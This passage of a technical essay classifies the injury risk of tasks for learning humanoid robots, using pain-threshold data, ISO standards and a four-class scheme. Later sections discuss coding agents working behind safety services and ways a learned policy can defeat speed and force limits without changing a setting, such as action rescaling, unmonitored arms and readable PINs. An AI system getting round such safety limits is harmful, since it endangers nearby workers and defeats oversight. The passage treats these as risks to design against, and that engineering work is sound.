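The same team also repeated the Mainz clamping test and got much lower pressures. On the chest muscle, their third quartile was about 60 N/cm², compared with 170 in the Mainz data. On the forefinger pad of the weaker hand, it was about 80 N/cm², compared with 270. Behrens and Pliske conclude that the Mainz pressures do not represent people's pain thresholds, and they recommend replacing them.

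Their comparison group of 11 people is a weak basis for overturning a study of 100. However, the forces in the two studies differed much less than the pressures, which suggests that the teams measured or analysed pressure differently, not that their subjects differed in sensitivity. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a Korean trial with 40 people, gives the lower values some support. It found that pain began at 53 to 148 N/cm² at joints, muscles and nerves, below most of ISO's limits for such places. DGUV has passed the Fraunhofer results to the standards committees for the next revision, so some of the limits may fall, and a task that only just passes today could then fail even if the robot hasn't changed.

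None of these experiments gives the speed at which a particular shape would break skin or bone. Ethics committees do not let researchers injure volunteers, so the tests end at pain, and the Korean trial went only as far as the most pain its subjects could bear. The volunteer data can therefore help an engineer show that a contact is mild, but they are much less useful for classifying the more dangerous tasks, which requires judging whether a contact would cause a bruise, a deep cut or a fracture.

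### Corners and blades

The calculation for task C assumed a blow from a flat side of the crate. If a corner with a contact area of 0.5 cm² hits the breastbone instead, the pressure limit for a blow, 240 N/cm², allows a force of only 120 N. The speed limit for the crate then falls from 0.49 to 0.21 m/s. The actual speed limit is lower still, because pressure under a corner is uneven and the pressure limit applies to its peak. A loaded crate is large, angular and heavy, and DGUV considers such workpieces unsuitable for robots that rely on limited force for safety.

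If a policy learns to tilt the crate for a better grip, a corner may arrive first instead of a flat side, at the same speed and with the same load. An engineer who checks only the speed would miss this change.

This calculation does not work for a blade. Suppose an edge 0.01 mm wide touches the back of a hand along 10 mm. The contact area is 0.001 cm², so the pressure limit of 190 N/cm² would allow a clamping force of 0.19 N, about the weight of four sheets of paper. No robot that can cut a packing strap could stay within that limit. The 0.19 N figure is also meaningless as a measure of safety, because the Mainz tests used a plunger with rounded edges and measured pain from pressure, not cutting.

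At a robot safety conference in 2016, Roberta Nelson Shea, a safety specialist at the robot maker Universal Robots, asked whether it is acceptable for a weak, force-limited robot to handle a knife (Control Design, *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*). For task D, it is sensible to leave the force calculation aside and assume that any contact between the moving blade and the worker causes a serious cut. The blade is just as sharp at low speed, although slowing the arm may give the worker more time to pull away.

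### Heads, children and patients

In task B the person is seated, which brings their face close to the path of the cup. The chest result is of little use for estimating what contact with the face would do. In the spring model, a blow of 280 N to the chest stores about 1.6 joules in the tissue. For the forehead, DGUV specifies a test spring of 150 N/mm, six times as stiff as the chest. That spring reaches 130 N, the forehead's limit for clamping, when it has stored only 0.06 joules, less than a twenty-fifth of the energy in the chest blow.

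DGUV wants designers to rule out contact with the head, even in foreseeable misuse. Where they cannot, they must minimize and measure it, and the eyes and larynx must never be a point of contact. The doctors in Magdeburg excluded the neck muscle from all tests because nerves that control vital functions run close to it, and a subject might have lost consciousness and fallen. For task B, these risks are reasons to bring the cup in low and from the side, and to prevent the policy from learning a shorter route past the face.

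The people in the studies were healthy adults, and DGUV warns against applying the Mainz results to people who are ill. ISO 10218-2 similarly applies to workplaces with working adults and excludes household robots, healthcare, and places open to the public. The limits are a reasonable starting point if the seated person in task B is a warehouse colleague, but not if that person is a hospital patient or a frail relative at home. For a child, even the stiffness and mass in the formula would be wrong.

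### Moving bases and falling robots

The estimates for tasks B and C apply only if the robot's base stays still. If a 150 kg base rolls forward while the arm holds out the cup, half of the base's mass is added to the effective mass, which rises from 12 to 87 kg. The speed limit for contact with the chest then falls from 0.58 to 0.34 m/s.

A still heavier robot would hardly change the result for a free-standing person. The formula never puts that speed limit below 0.28 m/s, because a person who is free to move is pushed along. If the person is against a wall, the limit keeps falling as the robot gets heavier, and the 150 kg base would reach the chest limit at 0.19 m/s. The formula also ignores the risk of wheels running over a foot. ISO 10218-2 does not cover the hazards of a robot arm travelling on a mobile platform, so assessing the two-armed robot while it travels requires other standards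 as well.

A humanoid robot can also injure someone by falling on them. If a 60 kg robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, it releases about 470 joules, roughly 300 times the energy that the spring model allows for the chest. Only part of that energy would reach a person underneath, but even one percent would exceed the limit. A monitored speed limit on the arms would not help, and cutting the power, the usual response to a fault, may make the robot fall. A separate standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to address such robots.

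A lawsuit against Figure AI, an American maker of humanoids, also concerns how hard a humanoid can hit. According to *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025), Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued it for wrongful termination in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that the company dismissed him days after he warned executives that its robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull".

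According to the complaint, as reported by Robotics & Automation News (2025), impact tests on the F.02 model produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull. A blog post, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, cites a further claim that the forces were more than 20 times the human pain threshold. The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that narrowly missed an employee and gashed a refrigerator's steel door. Futurism gives the depth as a quarter of an inch, and Robotics & Automation News as three quarters of an inch.

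Figure AI denies wrongdoing and attributes the whistleblower's dismissal to poor performance, according to Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*. These accounts date from the filing, before a court had examined the evidence, so the force figures remain allegations. Even if they are accurate, an engineer would need to know the arm's speed, the contact area and the stiffness of the test device before comparing them with the limits for a human head.

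## Assigning the task to a class

To decide how closely to check a learned change, engineers have to sort their injury estimates into a few classes. Several existing schemes grade robot danger, but none grades tasks. ISO's standard for industrial robots classifies the robot, its standard for control systems grades each safety function, and a research benchmark called ANNIE grades unsafe actions. A scheme for tasks can still borrow most of its parts from them.

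### Classes of robot

In 2025 ISO divided industrial robots into two classes. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) lists three conditions for Class I, the weaker class. The moving parts of each arm weigh at most 10 kg, the tool can move at no more than 250 mm/s, and the arm can press with no more than 50 N. The robot's construction must ensure that it meets all three. If only software keeps a stronger arm below 250 mm/s, the robot belongs in Class II.

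Ferraro and colleagues trace the 50 N threshold to the Mainz pain study. The threshold is below the force limit for every body part, including the 65 N limit for the face. ISO assumes a contact area of at least 0.5 cm², so the pressure at 50 N is at most 100 N/cm², which is also below every pressure limit.

The class determines how reliable the robot's safety functions have to be. Class I needs only performance level (PL) b, while Class II generally needs PL d. The previous edition set the same requirements for every industrial robot, regardless of size. IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of robots to fall into Class II.

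The invented robot also falls outside Class I, because each of its arms has 20 kg of moving parts and can exceed 250 mm/s. All five of its tasks, from folding towels to cutting straps, are therefore in the same class. If a robot's base moves during the work, the base's mass also counts towards the 10 kg limit, so very few mobile robots could qualify for Class I.

Even a Class I robot can do a dangerous task. It can push with up to 50 N, about the weight of 5 kg, which is enough to drive a blade deep into a hand. ISO leaves the hazards of particular applications, such as welding and laser cutting, to the second part of the standard. Ferraro and colleagues warn that a high-risk application may also need better safety functions than a Class I robot has. If a stop depends on a robot function at PL b and a gripper function at PL c, and their exact failure rates are unknown, the combination reaches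 PL b at most.

### Performance levels for safety functions

Performance levels come from ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. To find the level a safety function needs, designers imagine the machine without that function and use a risk graph, a decision tree with three questions. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide to the standard, explains how to answer them:

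- **Severity:** an injury is slight if it normally heals and serious if it is normally permanent or fatal.
- **Exposure:** exposure is frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there.
- **Avoidance:** people either have a realistic chance of escaping the hazard or scarcely any.

The three answers lead to one of eight end points, and Certifico's *10 steps to performance level* labels each of them with a level from a to e. Venus Automation's *Safety Guidelines* (2024) gives the failure rates that separate the levels. The last column below converts these rates into years of continuous operation.

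| Level | Answers that lead to it | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Slight injury, rare exposure, escape possible | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | Slight injury, with either frequent exposure or scarcely any escape | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | Slight injury, frequent exposure, scarcely any escape; or serious injury, rare exposure, escape possible | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
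| d | Serious injury, with either frequent exposure or scarcely any escape | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | Serious injury, frequent exposure, scarcely any escape | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

DGUV uses the example of a guillotine for cutting stacks of paper. The falling knife can amputate a hand, the operator reaches under it all day, and it drops too fast to escape, so the safety functions need PL e. DGUV rates the knife as much less dangerous at rest, because the cuts it then causes generally heal. Similarly, the blade in task D is far more dangerous while the robot is moving it than while it sits in a holder.

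According to IBF Solutions, the second part of ISO's robot standard lists default levels for most safety functions, such as PL c for an emergency stop and PL d for a protective stop or a monitored speed limit. Designers can use these defaults to save time, or choose a different level if they carry out a fuller risk assessment. For the blade in task D, the risk graph gives PL e for the protective stop, which is stricter than the default of PL d.

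DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) describes new guidance on whether people can avoid a hazard. Designers can conclude that people have scarcely any chance of escape if the hazard arises too fast, there is no room to get away, or the hazard is hard to notice. Unskilled users or complicated operation support that conclusion only when combined with other unfavourable factors.

DGUV tells designers to count only physical means of escape and to ignore any help from the controls, because the controls may fail. A policy's learned habit of moving slowly near people should not count either, because the next round of training may remove it.

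Designers may also lower the required level by one step if a hazardous event is unlikely, but the 2023 edition requires them to justify and document this. DGUV's older guide accepts a good accident record on comparable machines with the same operating concept as one justification, but this is weak for a robot that keeps learning.

A performance level also describes only the safety function. A protective stop at PL d may work for a century even if the robot's policy causes it to drop a crate every week. Engineers cannot simply calculate a performance level for the policy either. DGUV notes that the standard's section on software contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence.

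### Levels based on tools and people

*ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts unsafe robot arm actions into three levels. An action is critical if a dangerous tool, such as a knife or welding torch, comes too close to a space people can reach. It is dangerous if the robot shares a space with someone and moves too fast or lets go of an object too early, for example while handing over hot tea. It is risky if nobody is nearby but the robot might hit equipment or other objects.

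Under this scheme, the worst likely error would be critical in task D, dangerous in tasks B and C, and risky in tasks A and E. An engineer can classify the tasks in a minute because the result depends on the tool and whether anyone is there, which are both easy to see. The scheme also separates the blade from the towels, which ISO's robot classes do not.

The middle level is too broad to decide which changes need more review. It includes tasks with a cup of lukewarm water and tasks with a 10 kg crate that could break someone's foot. Huang and colleagues derive their levels from ISO's modes of collaborative operation, such as stopping when a person enters the workspace or slowing down as they approach. Those modes are ways to protect people, and which one a task needs doesn't determine how badly it could hurt someone.

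### Multiplying scores or setting a floor

An engineer then has to combine severity, exposure and avoidance into a single class. A common method is to score each factor, often from 1 to 5, and multiply the scores. Suppose an engineer scores a deep cut from the blade as 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood, and a bump from the cup as 2 and 4. The products are 5 and 8, so the cup would get the closer review.

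Many bumps may add up to more harm than one very rare cut, but multiplying the scores can't show this because they are only ranks. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

Multiplying the scores can even rank hazards in the wrong order. If each step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase, a hazard with scores of 5 and 1 has ten times the expected harm of a hazard with scores of 3 and 2. Their products are 5 and 6, so the smaller risk ranks higher. Adding the scores would rank these two correctly, but only because every step is tenfold, and an engineer rarely knows whether that is true.

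The alternative is to let the most severe injury a task could cause set its minimum class. A task that could cause a serious injury then goes into one of the upper classes, however unlikely the injury seems, and the other factors only determine which one. ISO's risk graph works partly like this, since a potential serious injury always leads to at least PL c.

A floor based on severity suits learning robots especially well. Severity depends largely on the tool, the load and the robot's top speed, which stay the same when training changes the policy's weights. Likelihood depends on the policy itself, so each round of training can make the old estimate obsolete. If severity were multiplied by likelihood, a robot that had handled a blade well for a year would get a lower score, and its next change would get a lighter review.

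The main objection to a floor is that an imaginative assessor can think of a way for almost any task to kill someone. A towel might fall on a stair, for example, and someone might slip on it. If every task ends up in the higher classes, the site will go back to reviewing everything equally. The floor therefore needs a definition of a credible injury. One workable rule is to count an injury as credible only if the assessor can write down a chain of events leading to it that requires at most one fault by the robot and one foreseeable mistake by a person. A dropped crate landing on a passer-by's foot easily meets this test.

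### Problems with risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that combines grades of severity and likelihood into a risk level. Setting a floor avoids multiplying scores, but other criticisms of risk matrices apply to any scheme with a few broad categories.

Broad categories hide large differences. In the risk graph, the "serious injury" category includes both a lost fingertip and a death. Small differences can also change the category. Exposure can count as rare if people enter the danger zone every 16 minutes, but it is frequent if they enter every 14 minutes. If the site has only a few review levels, this imprecision matters less because a finer estimate would usually lead to the same review. It still matters near a boundary, so assessors should record the actual interval as well as the category.

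Categories can also rank two tasks in the wrong order of expected harm. A floor makes this more likely because it puts a very rare amputation above a bruise that happens every week. But how much to check a change also depends on how soon staff would notice a fault. If a new policy bruises people, staff will notice within days and can restore the old one. A policy that causes one amputation in ten years may give no warning, so the review has to find the fault before the robot uses the policy.

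Another weakness is that assessors usually consider one event at a time. Spilling one cup in 10,000 sounds negligible, but a robot that handles 200 cups a day will spill one about every 50 days. Splitting a task into many small ones can also make the risk seem negligible, since each part then looks rare. Assessors can reduce the problem by counting all of a day's repetitions together. DGUV similarly treats exposure as the same whether one person enters the danger zone repeatedly or different people take turns.

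Finally, the answers depend on who gives them. A manager who is eager to deploy a robot may underestimate how often people are within its reach. A detailed calculation of probabilities would be less open to this bias, and it is the better choice where good failure data exist. But nobody has such data for a newly trained policy, so the probabilities would be guesses, however precise they looked. Written thresholds and a second assessor do less to reduce the bias, but a site can use them without failure data.

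### Damage to equipment

Equipment damage needs a separate scale from injury. The US military's MIL-STD-882E puts injury and financial loss on one scale, which makes all risks easy to compare, but damage to an expensive machine can then rank above an injury to someone's hand. A machine's owner can also insure it and decide to accept the risk, whereas a passing worker has made no such decision.

Two grades of damage are enough here. Damage is minor if the site can repair or replace the item within one shift, and major if it cannot. A torn towel is minor, while a broken spindle in task E's milling machine is major even if nobody was in the building. ANNIE would put both at its lowest level.

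Some equipment damage also endangers people. If the robot clamps a workpiece crookedly, the milling machine may throw it out once the spindle turns, when a worker may be nearby. If the robot bends the machine's guard, the guard may not protect the next operator. The assessor should enter such damage on the injury scale too, and should always do so for damage to a guard, sensor or stop, because people depend on these for their safety.

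The robot can also damage itself. Huang and colleagues note that hitting a wall or a machine may harm its joints, sensors or gripper. The arm that hits the milling machine at night also hands someone a cup in the morning, so engineers should inspect it after such a collision before it works near people again, even if the milling machine is undamaged.

### Four task classes

The following scheme uses the three questions of ISO's risk graph, but its classes are new and not part of any standard. Arabic numerals distinguish them from ISO's Class I and Class II for robots.

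| Task class | Worst credible injury | People within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, or slight | Rarely, if the injury is slight |
| 2 | Slight | Often |
| 3 | Serious | Rarely, or often but with a realistic chance of escape |
| 4 | Serious | Often, and with scarcely any chance of escape |

The scheme measures exposure differently from ISO 13849-1. The standard compares the time people spend in the danger zone with the operating time of the whole machine, while the scheme compares it with the running time of the task. Suppose the robot cuts straps for one 20-minute session in an eight-hour shift, with a worker beside the blade throughout. Under the standard, the worker is in danger for only about 4 percent of the operating time, so exposure could count as rare. Under the scheme, exposure is 100 percent, because the calculation leaves out the robot's harmless work during the rest of the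 shift.

Assessors count a safeguard only if the policy cannot change it. If nothing but training keeps the arm at 0.5 m/s, they have to assume the highest speed of which the arm is capable. Applied to the five tasks, the scheme gives these results:

| Task | Class | Reason | Equipment damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: folding towels | 1 | No credible injury, because a locked door keeps people out and opening it cuts power to the arms | Minor |
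| B: handing over a cup | 2 | A bump or a lukewarm spill is slight, but a person is in reach at every handover | Minor |
| C: lifting a crate | 3 | A dropped crate could break a foot, but someone passes only about every 20 minutes | Minor |
| D: cutting straps | 4 | The blade could cut deeply, and the worker is beside it throughout | Minor |
| E: loading the milling machine | 1 | No credible injury, because the guard is shut and the machine checks the clamping before it starts | Major |

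Each class depends on conditions that engineers have to maintain. Without the locked door, task A would move to class 3, because a fast, unrestricted arm could seriously injure anyone who walked in. The power cut also needs its own performance level, which designers have to determine as though the power cut did not exist.

Task B's class is based on the assumptions that the colleague is a healthy adult, the drink is cool, the arm cannot exceed 0.5 m/s and its path stays below the person's face. At that speed, a blow to the chest stays within the contact limit but would probably hurt.

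Task C counts as serious because of the falling crate, not the arm. In its guillotine example, DGUV treats broken bones as worse than the reversible injuries that crushing can cause. A crate that falls one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, so a passer-by has almost no chance to react. Only the light traffic keeps the task out of class 4. If traffic increases to one person every ten minutes, the task moves up to class 4, even if the robot has learned nothing new. A barrier that keeps feet out from under the crate would improve safety more than another estimate of the traffic.

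### A disagreement over hot tea

Suppose staff ask the robot to hand over freshly made tea instead of a cool drink. One assessor leaves task B in class 2 because most splashes would redden the skin and the redness would heal within days. The cup also holds little tea, and the person can see the cup approaching.

The other assessor imagines the whole cup landing in the person's lap. A seated person cannot jump back quickly, and wet clothing holds the heat against the skin. If the burn leaves a permanent scar, the injury is serious, and the task moves straight to class 4 because a person is always in reach and has little time to escape.

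The assessors agree about what the robot might do but disagree about the worst credible burn, and neither has made an obvious mistake. The jump of two classes also shows a weakness in the scheme, which has no category between an injury that heals and one that doesn't. A third grade of severity would make the jump smaller, but it would add another boundary that assessors could disagree about.

If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the site should use the higher class until new evidence or a change to the task resolves the disagreement. Here, changing the task is easier than studying burns. A cup with a lid that stays closed when it falls, or a dispenser that cannot produce hot drinks, would make the second assessor's chain of events much less credible, but telling the robot to be careful with tea would not.

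### Tasks the robot may not do alone

A robot may not do a class 4 task alone. For task D, it is best to change the task so that it is no longer class 4. DGUV prioritizes removing a hazard by design over adding safeguards. The site could replace the open blade with a cutter whose slot is too narrow for a finger. If the worst credible injury is then only a pinch, the task falls to class 2. Alternatively, the site could use a fence to keep the worker away from the blade. If the site can do neither, the worker should cut the strap while the robot, with no tool in its gripper, holds the box still.

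The household robot NEO, made by the US company 1X, shows how a manufacturer can exclude tasks by the objects they involve. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, 1X founder and chief executive Bernt Børnich told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that NEO cannot pick up hot, sharp or overly heavy things. It is unclear what counts as overly heavy. NEO can carry about 55 pounds (25 kg) (Merritt, 2026), so the exclusion may be partly a company rule and not only a hardware limit.

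A rule about objects is easy for owners to understand, and it would exclude the blade in task D and the hot tea. But it misses dangers that arise from how the robot uses or combines things. For example, it would allow a bottle of bleach, which is cool, light and blunt. A safe object can also become dangerous when a person stands underneath it.

The hardware has since improved. eWeek's *1X Reveals Humanoid Robotic Hands That Can Pour Tea, Zip Jackets* (2026) describes new hands with 25 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). 1X planned to fit them to the first robots it delivers to households, according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*. It is unclear whether 1X still excludes hot, sharp and heavy objects in the same way. Better hands may make a spill less likely, but the tea is just as hot, so under a severity floor better hands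 alone would not justify a lower class.

SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that NEO will also do only basic chores by itself for its first owners, with cooking blocked entirely at first. For an unfamiliar chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to steer the robot remotely with a virtual-reality headset. This may seem a simple way to do class 4 tasks, because the robot is no longer acting alone.

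Remote control makes a person responsible for each movement, but a blade can still injure someone. In an early press test, a person steered NEO throughout, yet it took two minutes to fold one garment and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A remote operator may also fail to see a hand approaching from the side. For task D, the operator should therefore cut only when the worker is out of reach, and someone on site should be able to stop the robot.

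SMARTmania reports that NEO learns from remote sessions and should need less help with similar work the next time. If an operator steers the invented robot through strap cutting, the recordings can teach its policy to cut straps unaided. The site needs to keep permission separate from ability, so task D stays in class 4 however well the policy learns the movement, until the blade, the layout or another part of the task changes.

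In 2024, Google DeepMind described AutoRT, an earlier system in which language models proposed tasks for a fleet of robots. Google DeepMind gave the models written rules against tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. For the invented robot, these rules would exclude tasks B and D and probably task E. A language model can misread a scene or ignore a rule, but AutoRT's robots also stopped if the force on their joints became too high, and a human supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight.

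## Limits the robot cannot relearn

A task may go into a lower class only if something outside the learning system limits the harm. The limit can be hardware, such as a motor too weak to injure anyone, or a safety function that the learning system cannot alter. A learned habit of moving slowly near people does not qualify, because further learning could change it.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety for robots that learn. At the lowest level, training only encourages the robot to respect a constraint, for example by reducing its reward when it moves too fast. At the middle level, the robot respects the constraint with a stated probability. At the highest level, which a fixed limit is meant to achieve, the robot always respects the constraint.

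Suppose a robot has handed over 10,000 cups without once exceeding 0.5 m/s. This record is good evidence about the policy that handed over those cups and can support releasing that policy. But it cannot lower the task class, which also determines how closely people will check later policies.

Even a guarantee at the highest level depends on assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. These assumptions differ for each kind of fixed limit, and a limit fails when its assumptions are wrong.

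### Weak motors and monitored limits

The simplest fixed limit is low power. If a motor cannot press with more than 50 N, training cannot make it press harder, and the limit does not depend on software that could fail. But a weak robot can still cut someone with a blade or scald them with a hot drink. Universal Robots' *Tabellen zu Sicherheitsfunktionen*, part of a manual for its force-limited arms, therefore tells users to consider the gripper and the workpiece as well as the arm. Low power also rules out much useful work, including lifting the crate in task C.

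A stronger arm needs monitored limits, which stop it when it exceeds a set value. Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions* lists limits on speed, force, momentum, power and joint position, among others. According to DGUV, a force limit usually needs a speed limit as well, because the arm keeps moving while it reacts to a contact.

A monitor covers only what it is designed to measure. Universal Robots limits speed at the elbow, at the flange where the tool attaches, and at tool points that the user defines, but the far corner of a crate may move faster than any of these. The company also measures speed relative to the arm's base. If a mobile robot with one of these arms rolls forward at 0.6 m/s while the arm reaches forward at 0.5 m/s, the hand approaches a person at 1.1 m/s without exceeding a limit of 0.5 m/s. The invented robot therefore needs a separate safety function that keeps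 its mobile base still while the arms work near people.

### Slowing down near people

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and a surrounding warning field. The robot moves at its normal speed while both fields are empty, slows steadily as someone crosses the warning field, and stops when they enter the protective field.

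The formula for how much distance the robot must keep used to be in ISO's technical specification. According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO has moved it to a normative annex of the 2025 standard, which makes it a requirement, unlike the annex on contact forces. The required distance D is:

D = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + B + C + Z

Here vₕ is the person's speed towards the robot and vᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person. Tᵣ is the time the system takes to react, and Tₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop. B is the robot's braking distance, C is how far a body part could intrude before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions.

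*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives example values for a small arm. The person moves at 0.8 m/s and the robot at 0.3 m/s, the system reacts in 0.08 seconds, and the arm stops in another 0.15 seconds. C is 8 cm and Z totals 4 cm. If the arm brakes steadily, B is about 2 cm and the required distance is 35 cm. More than half of that comes from the person's movement, so the limit fails if people move much faster than the designers assumed. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the required distance would be about 53 cm.

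Generous assumptions slow production. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) object in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that the usual method treats human speed as constant, which makes the robot stop unnecessarily. They use measurements of the person's acceleration to predict the smallest distance more accurately. The slowdown can be modest even with ISO's formula. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a stop zone around each part of the arm grew and shrank with that part's speed, and production took 11 percent longer than with no safety stops.

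Distance monitoring cannot protect the person in task B at the moment of the handover, because they have to reach the cup.

### Keep-out zones and tool locks

A keep-out zone is a region the robot may not enter. With Universal Robots' arms, engineers define planes that the tool, or the tool and elbow, may not cross, and the arm slows down early enough to stop before the plane. In task B, such a zone could cover the space around the person's face. But the zone's position is also relative to the base, so if the robot parks 20 cm too far forward, the zone shifts by 20 cm too and may no longer cover the face. The face may also move out of the zone if the person leans forward.

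A tool lock keeps a dangerous tool, such as a blade, in its holder except during an approved task. While the blade is locked in place, the robot cannot cut anyone with it, however the robot moves. The lock does not prevent cuts from other sharp objects within the robot's reach, such as scissors left on the table. Robots can learn to use such objects, so staff also have to keep the table clear.

Engineers need to prevent the learning system from changing any of these limits. A safety controller from the robot maker ABB accepts a new configuration only from an authorised user with a PIN. This protects the limits as long as nobody stores the PIN where a coding agent can read it.

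### Switching to a simple controller

In the Simplex arrangement, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, a simple, verified controller can take over from a more capable but unverified one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it to test complex new controllers safely and to update control software during operation; a learning robot needs much the same protection.

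For task B, the learned policy could propose a movement, and a decision module would predict where the arm will be afterwards and whether the simple controller could still stop it safely from there. The movement would go ahead only if it could. Otherwise, the simple controller would take over, slow the arm and hold the cup upright. Once the arm is safe and stable, the module could return control to the policy, a step that *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) includes in its design.

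The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the learned controller's freedom depends on how large a region engineers can certify for recovery. Their system for mobile robots chooses among several simple controllers to enlarge that region. It stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults and when the capable controller was trained by imitation.

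Certification is probably harder for a robot that cuts or presses things. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) points out that the physics changes abruptly when an arm goes from moving freely to touching, sticking or sliding. A single mathematical proof of safety often fails to cover all of these conditions. The predictions behind certification also depend on an accurate model of the robot's body, and *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) warns that an outdated model can undermine every other safety mechanism.

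The simple controller also needs a safe action to take. A parked arm can usually just stop, provided its grippers hold their load when the power goes off. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines a harder case, the walking humanoid. Cutting its power makes it fall, so a safe stop means standing still in balance.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a work cell for a Unitree G1 humanoid with a light curtain, an emergency stop and a safety controller. Established methods can certify those parts but not yet the robot's response to them, because that response depends on the robot's balancing policy. If the policy keeps learning, it can change even how the robot stops, so the stop does not qualify as a fixed limit.

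### Coding agents behind fixed limits

*ENPIRE*, the project in which coding agents revise a robot's training infrastructure, puts some of these ideas into practice. Researchers at Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, set up eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, several cameras, a workstation and its own coding agent.

People take part mainly in the first stage, when they help the agents build three services for each task. A safety service confines the arms to permitted positions and movements. If a policy breaks these limits, the attempt counts as a failure and the scene resets. A checking service uses camera images and sometimes force estimates to determine whether an attempt succeeded. People provide a few minutes of recorded successes and failures to help the agents develop this service. A reset service puts the objects back for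 the next attempt. Once the services are ready, the agents can use them but not modify them.

In the second stage, the agents work alone. They read papers and logs, rewrite the training code, run trials on the arms and copy successful ideas from one another. They have unrestricted internet access and need no approval for individual commands.

The tasks include pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, putting pins into 4 mm holes, seating graphics chips in a motherboard, and tying and cutting zip ties. To cut a tie, the robot picks up a pair of scissors and closes them on the tail. Learning to push the block took about five hours with one agent and one station, and about two hours with eight of each. For the pins, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. In one comparison, all three coding agents solved the block task in simulation, but two failed on real arms.

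The best policies reached a 99 percent success rate, but the *ENPIRE* project page defines this as success within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a policy that failed 56 percent of them would still reach 99 percent. The robot can learn from seeing a failed try, so the real failure rate per try may be quite different. Each failed try with scissors near someone's hand is another chance to cut them, whereas a failed try with a pin wastes a few seconds.

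The researchers measured success, time, computing costs and how much of the time the robots were in use. They did not report how often policies broke the safety limits, how often arms collided, or how many parts they damaged. Counting the violations should have been easy, since each one ended an attempt. They also did not compare the results with runs that had no limits, or test whether an agent could get around the limits. The stations ran unattended, so the results show little about the safety of people beside the arms.

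One physical safeguard is a limit on the gripper's torque, which makes it stall on a misaligned part instead of breaking something. This protects the equipment well, but a grip strong enough to close scissors through a plastic tie could probably close them on a finger too. Software also sets this limit, and the agents' tools for building reset routines include commands for gripper torque. An assessor would need to check that no policy can raise the limit.

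The services also stay fixed only as long as the barrier between them and the coding agent holds. At each station, the server that passes commands to the arms runs on the same workstation as the agent, and a software sandbox confines the agent to its own code repository. Luo and colleagues recommend that an independently controlled service keep authority over emergency stops, workspace limits and safety-critical calibration. A separate safety controller would meet this recommendation better than a sandbox on a shared machine.

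### Defeating a limit without touching it

A learned change can make a limit useless even if no setting changes. Luo and colleagues warn that a safeguard holds only for the controller, action scaling and reset routine that engineers used when they validated it.

Many policies output numbers on a standard scale, and action scaling converts these into physical movements using the range of movements in the training data. *FAN* (2026) shows that updating this range changes what the same output means. Suppose outputs from −1 to 1 stand for speeds from −0.8 to 0.8 m/s, and engineers cap outputs at ±0.625 to limit the arm to 0.5 m/s. If new demonstrations widen the range to 1.2 m/s in each direction, the same cap allows 0.75 m/s. A safety function that measures the arm's actual speed would detect the excess speed.

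A safety monitor may not cover a robot's second arm. If task B has always used the right arm, engineers may have set limits only for that arm, and a new policy might then steady the cup with the left arm, which has no limits. ABB's safety controller does not support multi-axis units other than the robot itself, so engineers cannot assume that one controller covers everything that moves. Even when both arms have limits, they can trap a hand between them while each stays below its own speed limit.

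A new tool changes which point on the robot moves fastest. If the wrist turns at 2 radians per second and the gripper's tip is 20 cm from the joint, the tip moves at 0.4 m/s. If a longer tool puts the tip 40 cm from the joint, the tip moves at 0.8 m/s. A monitor still configured for the gripper will calculate 0.4 m/s and let the movement continue.

A heavier load or a more outstretched arm can lengthen the stopping distance. Suppose the stopping time in the earlier example of distance monitoring rises from 0.15 to 0.45 seconds. The required distance grows from 35 to 64 cm, but the robot still begins to stop only when someone is 35 cm away. Universal Robots offers a limit on stopping distance that slows the arm so it can always stop in time. This can prevent the problem if the controller has the correct load.

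### The same limit for a cup and a blade

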